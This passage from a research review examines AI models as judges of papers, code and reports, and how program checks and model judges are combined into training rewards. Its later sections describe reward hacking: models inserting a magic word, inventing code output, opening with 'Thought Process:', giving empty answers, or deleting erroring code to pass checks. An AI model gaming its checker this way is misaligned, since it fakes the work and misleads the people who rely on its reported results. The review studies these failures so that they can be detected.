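|---|---:|
| Final answer of a competition mathematics solution against the answer key | 46% |
| Legal citations in public comments on regulations | 11–13% |
| Arithmetic in the tables of machine-learning papers | 8% |
| Company revenue and earnings in press releases against official filings | 0.6% |
| Statcheck and GRIM on machine-learning papers | 0% |

Some simpler checks apply more widely. For example, half of the press releases contained dates that a program could test for consistency. But on the machine-learning papers, all the checks combined predicted acceptance barely better than guessing (0.508).

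Acceptance and citations don't measure truth, so that result doesn't mean the checks fail to find errors. A paper with a wrong result can attract many citations, and a conference can reject a correct one for being dull. The trained model may also have learned features unrelated to quality. For conference acceptance, the researchers listed 43 such features, including grammatical slips typical of non-native writers. Removing the influence of these features cut the model's score from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the 0.668 that programs and criteria had reached. The correction probably removes some real differences in quality too, but much of what the criteria seemed to miss about acceptance may be bias. For citations, the score stayed at 0.773 after the same correction, above the criteria's 0.724, though that task used only 478 papers.

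### Reading code without running it

It is easier to measure whether code is correct than whether people like it, because tests can check the judge's verdict afterward. Dong also tested CrossAudit, discussed earlier for its checks of sources and data, on scientific code. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs for single steps of research problems, and tests written by scientists showed that 81 were defective and 150 were correct. GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times without seeing the tests, and a serious objection in any reading counted as a flag.

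At first, the judge's instructions opened with the whole research problem, and it flagged more than two-thirds of the correct programs. Some of its objections were that the program solved only one step. Dong then rewrote the instructions to name the single step as the task, without changing the programs. The last column follows from the study's figures:

| Task given to the judge | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Flagged programs that were defective |
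|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole problem, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 41% |
| Single step, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 52% |
| Single step, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 63% |

Flagging every program would have given 35% in the last column, so the judge did only slightly better with the original instructions. The new instructions nearly halved false rejects but raised false accepts from 12.3% to 27.2%. Having the judge read each program eight times instead of once caught another 11% of the defective programs but wrongly flagged another 16% of the correct ones. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because an expert audit of the same benchmark found self-contradictory instructions and tests that reject correct solutions.

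In a second test, on short general-purpose programs, the ranking of two judges depended on whether minor comments counted as flags. The 110 defective programs had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. When only serious objections over eight readings counted, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 30.0% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 3.6%. When minor comments counted too, Terra flagged 34.5% and Sonnet 59.1%. However, Sonnet also commented on 34.0% of the correct programs, compared with Terra's 19.3%, and a comment on a defective program may not be about the actual defect.

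Three judges, including these two, missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in every reading. Two models then compared those programs with their instructions and agreed that in 44 cases the instructions did not specify what the hidden tests required. No person confirmed this, but if the models are right, a more careful reading would not have helped in those cases unless someone had first written down the missing requirement.

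### The same rubric, another judge

Different judges can reach different verdicts even when they use the same detailed rubric. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who traced misplaced numbers in papers by AI agents, had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of those papers for integrity with the original judge's instructions, rubric and grading code. The original judge had passed six papers, and the new one passed 12, including seven that the original had failed.

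Random variation doesn't explain the difference between the judges, because each gave the same answer on at least 93% of the rubric's items when it graded the same paper again. The two judges agreed with each other on 81% of the integrity items. Both passed most items, so they would often have agreed by chance, and the agreement score that corrects for this was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. A judge can therefore be consistent and still be wrong.

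The researchers didn't settle which judge was right about the disputed items. The new judge was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, the company that makes it, but the difference between companies could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size. The two judges also ran in different software and had different access to the files. But both judges ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, so a comparison between groups may be more reliable than a pass rate.

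People have the same trouble applying written rules. As described earlier, three statisticians often disagreed about whether an AI agent's analysis was sound. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's inspections reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

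### Finding errors in manuscripts

Models have become much better at finding errors in papers since 2025. That year, the SPOT benchmark collected published papers with errors serious enough for a correction or retraction. As Dong recounts, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of a model's reports were right. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. By June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro could find more than half of the errors in one part of SPOT, according to *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). The two results aren't directly comparable, because that part contains only faulty equations and proofs in mathematics and computer science, while most errors in SPOT as a whole involve images, such as duplicated figures.

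In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured false alarms as well as missed errors. One copy of GPT-5 lists possible mistakes in a paper, and a second removes those it considers wrong. In 60 published AI papers, this system reported 316 mistakes, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). In one paper, it found a dataset size given as 30 million pairs instead of about 0.3 million. The system had no search tool, so the correct figure must have come from its training.

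The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers to find out what the system missed. The system found 60% of them, ranging from 67% of errors in mathematics to 54% of wrong cross-references. A paper that passes this review may still contain many mistakes.

Judging how much a mistake mattered was harder than confirming that it was a mistake. People considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The system marked 62 of those as substantive, along with 14 that people considered minor. An author who corrected only the mistakes the system marked as substantive would have left 24 substantive ones in place.

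Many newer tests don't measure false alarms. *K2-Horizon* includes one with 717 known problems in 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis and mostly identified from corrections the authors made later. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 problems per paper, while the other models reported between two and seven. The papers have an average of only 3.6 known problems each, so if each report describes a different problem, at least 11 of Astra's 15 are not on the list. These may be real errors that the authors never noticed, or mistakes by the model. The test doesn't penalise them either way, so a model can improve its score by reporting more problems.

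Judges also miss some kinds of error more than others. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a system that summarised each paper as it read found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single reading did. The two methods found almost the same share of altered mathematical symbols, 47% and 46%. Computer algebra could catch some of those. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test with 100 errors planted in papers, every system struggled with omissions. A list of required items would help, because a program can detect an empty field more easily than a reader can spot a missing paragraph.

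A judge's overall score for a paper can be even less informative than its list of errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open models on conference submissions. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. When the models read only the text, their averages for all groups were between 7.0 and 7.2. They found 12.1% of planted errors, or 22.2% when instructed to compare claims with the tables and figures. Current models find far more errors, but the study is a reason to check a judge's scores on known good and bad papers before relying on them.

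### When a good fit gives the wrong answer

A report with no visible error can still reach a wrong conclusion because its model of the world leaves something out. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI agents recognise this while making a measurement. It didn't test judges of reports, but a judge who sees that a model fits the data closely also has to decide whether the model leaves something out.

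The agent has to find out how well a plate of unknown material conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how quickly it loses heat to the air. It receives the results of one heating experiment, designs up to four more, and fits a simulator to the data. For each property, it then gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The "real" plate is also a simulation, with more detailed physics, so the researchers know the true values and don't need a model to judge the answers.

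In 38 of the tasks, the agent's simulator lacked some of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. In one such case, the simulator's best fit looked almost perfect but gave a conductivity 12% too low. Across the 38 tasks, the stated ranges contained the true value 99% of the time for Claude Fable 5.2 and 94% for GPT-6 Astra. For the other seven models at their default settings, the figure was between 20% and 62%, although their ranges were given with 95% confidence.

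Lower scores are better, so narrow ranges have an advantage, but missing the true value carries a heavy penalty. The score is the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. If the true value lies outside the range, 40 times its distance from the nearer end, on the same scale, is added. In one task the true conductivity was 0.70. Astra's range of 0.68 to 0.72 scored 0.025, while Claude Opus 5.5's range of 0.80 to 1.75 scored 0.34 + 40 × 0.058, or about 2.66. A vague but correct range of 0.35 to 1.40 would have scored 0.60.

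Opus got the wrong answer because this plate's conductivity rises with temperature, but the simulator used a constant value. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment, whereas Astra also heated it gently, which kept the temperature close to the one in the question. Opus's two fits gave different conductivities, which was a warning sign. Extending the line through them to zero heating gives 0.71, almost exactly the right answer.

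A judge who tested only predictions would have passed Astra and the current Claude models on every task with missing physics. They correctly predicted a new measurement within their stated ranges each time, even when their values for the material were wrong. Asking for an explanation is not enough either, because even when Opus had correctly named the missing physics, its ranges were wrong 23% of the time.

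Telling three of the Claude models to widen their ranges because the simulator might be wrong made no difference. Telling them to look for conditions in which the simulator is accurate improved their scores, but their ranges contained the truth barely more often. More reasoning helped much more. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus's ranges contained the truth 93% of the time, up from 62%, but it wrote about 22 times as much text. Two older or smaller models and one recent open model did not improve their scores at higher reasoning settings. These results come from one laboratory problem, so the percentages may not carry over to other fields.

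### Making a judge give its evidence

A judge's verdict is easier to trust if other people can check the reasons for it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a judge that inspects the complete files of a research project and looks for 45 kinds of failure. The judge must support each problem it reports with a log line, a file name, a code identifier or an exact value. A program rejects any assessment that cites too little evidence, and the judge must then rewrite it.

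The researchers compared the judge's findings with those of human experts on 50 projects. The judge's agreement score was 0.75, and it found 81% of the failures the experts had identified. A model that read only the record of the agent's actions, in a single pass, scored 0.53 and found 64%. The whole difference can't be attributed to the requirement to cite evidence, because the judge could also open the files and run code. The experts agreed less with each other about failures of reasoning than about failures that leave a trace in a file, so the judge's results on reasoning deserve less trust.

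Citations let a program discard some bad objections before a person reads them. For example, a program that counted rows and columns could have exposed many of Claude Haiku 4.5's false alarms in Dong's test on data tables, described earlier. But if a judge objects that a table's 120 rows are too few to support the conclusion, a program can confirm the row count and the objection may still be wrong.

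## Combining program checks and model judgment in one reward

Training requires one number for each answer, so when a program checks part of the work and a model judges the rest, the developer has to decide how to combine the two results. That decision can affect which answers the model being trained learns to give. Someone reading an evaluation can keep the results separate and weigh, for example, a confirmed row count against a doubtful objection.

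### Sums and gates

The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

reward = λ × C + (1 − λ) × Q

C is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, Q is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the weight of the check. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) uses this formula to evaluate phone assistants. A program tests whether the assistant messaged the right person or set the right alarm, and a model judges qualities such as communication style. The judge's score gets more weight when more of a task's requirements depend on the user's preferences. DataPRM's training reward, described earlier, was also a weighted sum.

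Suppose answer A fails the check but gets 0.95 from the judge, while answer B passes and gets 0.5. With weights of 0.2 for the check and 0.8 for the judge, A earns 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 and B earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60, so training favours the answer that failed. If the check has weight λ and the judge has weight 1 − λ, B earns more once λ exceeds about 0.31. With λ above 0.5, no failing answer can outrank a passing one, whatever the judge's scores.

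A gate multiplies the two results instead:

reward = C × Q

A now earns 0 and B earns 0.5. But a good answer also earns 0 if the check wrongly rejects it, and the model learns nothing from a question when every answer fails.

Two data analysis systems use gates that check very little. In *VeriGraph*, C is 1 if the agent submitted its findings in a form that the program can extract, and Q is the judge's score divided by the maximum. An agent that joined two tables wrongly but submitted its findings properly would pass this gate, and only the judge could catch the error. *Sports Agent* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers sports questions by querying databases. Where a reference query exists, a program runs it and the agent's query and compares the results. For open-ended analysis, a model judges the answer several times, but only if the agent has called a tool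 and finished properly. The trained model beat the larger Qwen3.8-Max on sports data, but that result also reflects new training examples, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The physics reward described earlier also has a gate, but it scores whatever passes against a numerical solution instead of asking a judge.

### Asking the judge only when the rules can't decide

*SearchArt* (2026), which trains agents to answer hard questions by searching the web, uses a language model to judge an answer only when rules can't match it to the reference. The rules compare the two as text, numbers or sets, for example, and the reward is 1 if they match. A failed match is treated as inconclusive, because the agent may have used another name for the same person or answered in another language. The language model then compares the answer with the reference and gives a score from 0 to 1.

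These rules can accept an answer but never reject one. Any wrong answer they don't match goes to the judge, and if the judge accepts it, the agent is rewarded for it. To catch this, the developers use a second model, an auditor, to search the agent's attempts for signs that the agent is exploiting the judge. They add each newly discovered trick to the auditor's instructions, and keep the revised instructions only if the auditor then catches at least 95% of the tricks in a test set and flags fewer than 5% of normal attempts.

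The full reward adds two smaller terms for the agent's conduct:

reward = outcome + λ₁ × format + λ₂ × turns

The format term is 1 if every tool call is well formed and 0 otherwise. The turns term is highest for searches of moderate length and negative for very short or very long ones. Because the terms are added together, a malformed call lowers the reward by only λ₁, even though the developers describe correct format as a hard constraint. A wrong answer also receives λ₁ + λ₂ if its tool calls are well formed and its search is of moderate length.

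Other systems choose one source of reward for each task instead of mixing two in one answer. *OMNI-THINKER* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses checks for mathematics and code and a model judge for creative writing. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a checking program for a question or finds a suitable reward model, a model trained to score answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of mathematics, code, translation and chat. The model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 60.5% to 11.3% when one general reward model was used for every task, but rose from 60.5% to 73.6% with RLAR. Rewards the researchers picked by hand, including an exact-answer check for mathematics, gave only 42.4%, so the choice of reward can't be the whole explanation.

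### Ranking answers within the groups that the check forms

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) wanted the reward model to add detail to the program's check without overriding it. They first compared the two methods on 750 answers to hard-to-check mathematics problems. One checking program accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the right ones. A reward model at a lenient setting rejected only 8% of the right answers but accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

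Their method, HERO, uses the check to divide the answers to a question into a passing group and a failing group. The reward model then ranks the answers inside each group:

- failing answer: reward = −α + 2α × p
- passing answer: reward = 1 − β + 2β × p

Here p is the answer's position between the lowest reward-model score in its own group, passing or failing, (0) and the highest (1). α and β set how much the reward model can change an answer's reward. Suppose both are 0.05, three failing answers have reward-model scores of 1, 3 and 5, and two passing answers have scores of 2 and 6. The failing answers earn −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the passing ones earn 0.95 and 1.05, so the failing answer that scored 5 still earns far less than the passing answer that scored 2.

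Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using each signal alone and then HERO. The table shows its average accuracy. Before this training, the model scored 48.2% on the easy-to-check tests and 47.1% on the hard-to-check tests.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
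| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every row. With a second, weaker model, it beat the better of the checker and the reward model, each used alone, by 2.0 to 5.6 points. GPT-4o graded the tests that are hard to check, so those scores depend on another model's judgment. One of these tests uses textbook questions from a science reasoning collection and provides the only evidence from outside mathematics. After training on the easy problems, HERO scored 59.3% on it, compared with 53.1% for the checker and 52.0% for the reward model.

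A plain weighted sum of the same two signals did little better than the checker alone. Its best average on the easy tests was 58.7%. On a set of 250 problems that are hard to check, it reached 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone and 73.2% for HERO.

Training with the reward model alone was also unstable. In one run on problems that are hard to check, the reward model's average score for the answers rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 training steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and later to almost zero. The accuracies in the table presumably come from before such a collapse.

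HERO's narrow ranges protect less than they seem to if the training procedure divides by the group's standard deviation, as in the version described earlier. Suppose all three answers to a question fail and receive rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05. After the division, these become −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The wrong answer that the reward model scored highest is then reinforced as strongly as a right answer might be in another group.

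Having a model grade the answers that fail a program check may be less dangerous than it sounds. In Tao and colleagues' tests of HERO, grading the failing answers helped more than grading the passing ones, perhaps because the checker had rejected some correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a step scorer only when every answer in a group had failed. The model didn't learn to exploit the scorer under that restriction, although it had when the scorer supplied the whole reward.

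HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a question by a larger weight when the reward model's scores vary more. The same division by the standard deviation cancels this weight. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting added 1.2 points on the easy tests, so either they trained without the division or that gain is noise.

### Rubrics that mix checks and judgments

A rubric lets designers choose whether a program or a model scores each criterion. Plesner and colleagues also allow negative criteria, which describe things an answer should not do. They calculate the reward by dividing the total weight of the criteria that apply to the answer by the total of the positive weights.

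Consider a report on the clinic from the start, where average waiting time fell from 41 to 36 minutes after a new booking system:

| Criterion | Weight | Who decides | Report 1 | Report 2 |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| The reported fall matches the data | 5 | Program | Yes | No |
| The report explains how it counted missed appointments | 3 | Model | Yes | Yes |
| The report explains the limits of a before-and-after comparison | 2 | Model | No | Yes |
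| The report claims without evidence that the system caused the fall | −4 | Model | Yes | No |

The positive weights add up to 10. Report 1 scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10 = 0.4, and report 2 scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the judge misses the causal claim in report 1, the 4-point penalty is not applied and the report's reward doubles to 0.8.

Report 2 wins although its main number is wrong, because a rubric score is still a weighted sum. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, add a gate to prevent this. They mark some criteria as essential and give zero reward to an answer that fails any of them or only partly meets two. If matching the data were an essential criterion, report 2 would receive zero reward.

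In their system, a program decides whether a checkable criterion is met. A language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. The model is not given the correct value, because it might copy it. It is also not given the image that the question is about, because it might work out the answer itself and attribute it to the response.

Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on responses designed to deserve no credit. With the program, the system wrongly gave credit for 11.5% of the criteria in responses with no final answer and 18.0% in responses designed to fool it. When a model did the comparison as well, the rates were 15.1% and 21.2%. The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary responses (95.0% and 95.3%), so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

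Training with these rubrics also beat training on a check of the final answer. Across 15 tests that involve images, the average score rose from 76.4% to 77.7%, from 76.4% to 78.1% and from 77.4% to 78.2% with three different sets of training data. Results were mixed on the chart tests, which are the closest to data analysis. On ChartQA, the score rose by half a point with one set of training data, stayed the same with another and fell by 0.7 points with the third. On the reasoning questions in CharXiv, which uses charts from scientific papers, the score fell by 1.0 point with one set and rose by 4.3 and 0.6 points with the other two.

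### How random errors weaken a reward

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 30% of right ones. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 on average and a right answer 0.7. The gap between them is 0.6, where a perfect checker would give 1. If the errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the general rule is

gap = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate.

The training procedure compares each answer's reward with its group's average, so the 0.1 that even wrong answers earn cancels out. The remaining signal is weaker but still favors correct answers. If the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers falls to zero, that signal disappears, and if the gap is negative, training makes wrong answers more likely.

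Experiments mostly fit this rule. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which left a gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. It failed to learn when half were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the rule predicts only slower learning. The two error rates also aren't interchangeable in practice. In a coding study where the gap was 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts.

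A weighted sum shrinks the gap further, because it multiplies the gap by the check's weight, λ. With λ = 0.2 and a gap of 0.6, the check gives right answers an average advantage of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the judge scores wrong answers 0.15 higher on average, perhaps because they sound more confident, its weight of 0.8 gives them an advantage of 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, which cancels the check's contribution.

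### Errors that a model can learn

Nothing a model writes can make a random error more likely. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, and the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They had a perfect checker, so they could add one fault at a time:

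| Fault in the checker | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Learning slowed, but final accuracy was usually similar |
| It rejects right answers in one common format | Learning slowed until the model dropped the format |
| It accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
| It accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stopped improving too early |
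| It accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

Gupta and Joshi quote accuracies of 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. The "python" fault did more damage because, to include the word, the model began writing code it had no way to run and then made up the output, whereas a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. For the sum above, the model with the "python" fault answered −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637.

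The rate of a systematic error can also grow during training. In the "python" case, the checker accepted few wrong answers at first because few contained the word, but each one it accepted made another more likely. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low.

The result for near misses matters most for scientific work, because almost every numerical check has a tolerance. By about the 50th training step, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so training no longer rewarded greater precision. Accuracy collapsed when the checker's errors were asymmetric around the right value, even though the symmetric version had a higher error rate. Xin, who found the checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000, ran no training, but these experiments suggest that such a checker could teach a model to approximate large numbers.

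Real judges also have faults that models learn to exploit in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to begin 94% of its outputs with "Thought Process:" because its judge tended to accept answers that opened this way. In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted.

A fallback judge can make this problem worse while improving the measured error rates. Suppose a set of rules accepts 70% of right answers and no wrong ones, and the judge behind it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Of the right answers, the judge checks only the 30% that the rules missed, so the combination rejects 1.5% of right answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers rises from 0.70 with the rules alone to 0.885 with the fallback. But the remaining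 errors are nearly all false accepts by the judge. If a model can learn to trigger them, the rules alone are the safer reward.

Fallbacks often help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, adding a small model that rechecks rejected answers improved accuracy in mathematics by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. The study didn't report how often that model accepts wrong answers.

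### When a cheap judge is good enough

Plesner and colleagues found that cheap, error-prone judges were good enough for training. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a language model to score every criterion of the rubric. Three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the results. Averaged over all the tests, training with the cheap judge Gemma 4 26B came within one percentage point of training with the best judge tried and delivered 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Opus.

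A judge's agreement with the expensive models only roughly predicted how well it worked in training. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score of 0.76 and was among the best judges for training. Qwen3 8B had about the same score, but when it judged its own answers in training, it ended up worse than before. Training with a judge that scored 0.54 also left the smallest model well below its starting point.

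These findings conflict less with those on systematic errors than they appear to. The experiments with reversed rewards involve errors that a model can't learn to cause, while the "python" experiment involves an error that is easy to cause and is rewarded every time. An overall agreement score counts both kinds of error together, which would explain how two judges with the same score can have opposite effects.

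Some systematic errors are also hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points. The amount of wrongly accepted code didn't grow over 800 training steps. Unlike a magic word, a wrong program that passes one task's tests doesn't give the model a trick that works on other tasks.

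Two doubts remain about the cheap judges. First, a run that stops early can look safer than it is, because models may take time to find a judge's biases. When researchers deliberately gave judges eight different biases, models found six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Second, cheap and expensive language models may share biases, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge. If both reward confident phrasing, a model that learns to sound confident will also get high marks from Opus. Plesner and colleagues also chose Gemma after seeing the training results, and never trained a model with one of the expensive graders as its judge, so nobody knows how much better that might have worked.

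Gupta and Joshi cite another, less encouraging study of medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge prevented this, but a better judge can't make up for important things a rubric leaves out. When judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the untrained model on 78% of the questions.

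### Which results carry over to data analysis

The evidence on how checker errors affect training comes almost entirely from mathematics, code and medical questions. For science, Gupta and Joshi report how often a weak judge errs on rubrics. It wrongly accepted 19.8% of the criteria that an answer failed and wrongly rejected 4.4% of those the answer met, compared with 10.3% and 6.8% on medical rubrics. On the science rubrics, the judge therefore accepted 95.6% of met criteria and 19.8% of failed ones, a gap of about 0.76. With a gap that large, random errors would not be a serious problem, but most of these errors are false accepts, which a model can exploit.

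An agent can exploit rewards for data analysis in several such ways. If a gate only tests whether the code ran, the agent can learn to delete whatever causes an error, as one model did in the MOOSE simulations. When a check requires a reported number to appear somewhere in the agent's files, the agent can pass by producing more files. If a judge sees only the written report, and a confident summary scores as well as a proper analysis, the agent has no reason to do the analysis properly. An agent could use all of these exploits in every task, as with the magic word but not the leaky programming tests.

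Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the two error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. For an agent that analyses data, the trusted measure could be accuracy on datasets whose true values the developers know and never use in training. If the reward keeps rising while that accuracy stays flat, the agent is probably learning the checker's mistakes.
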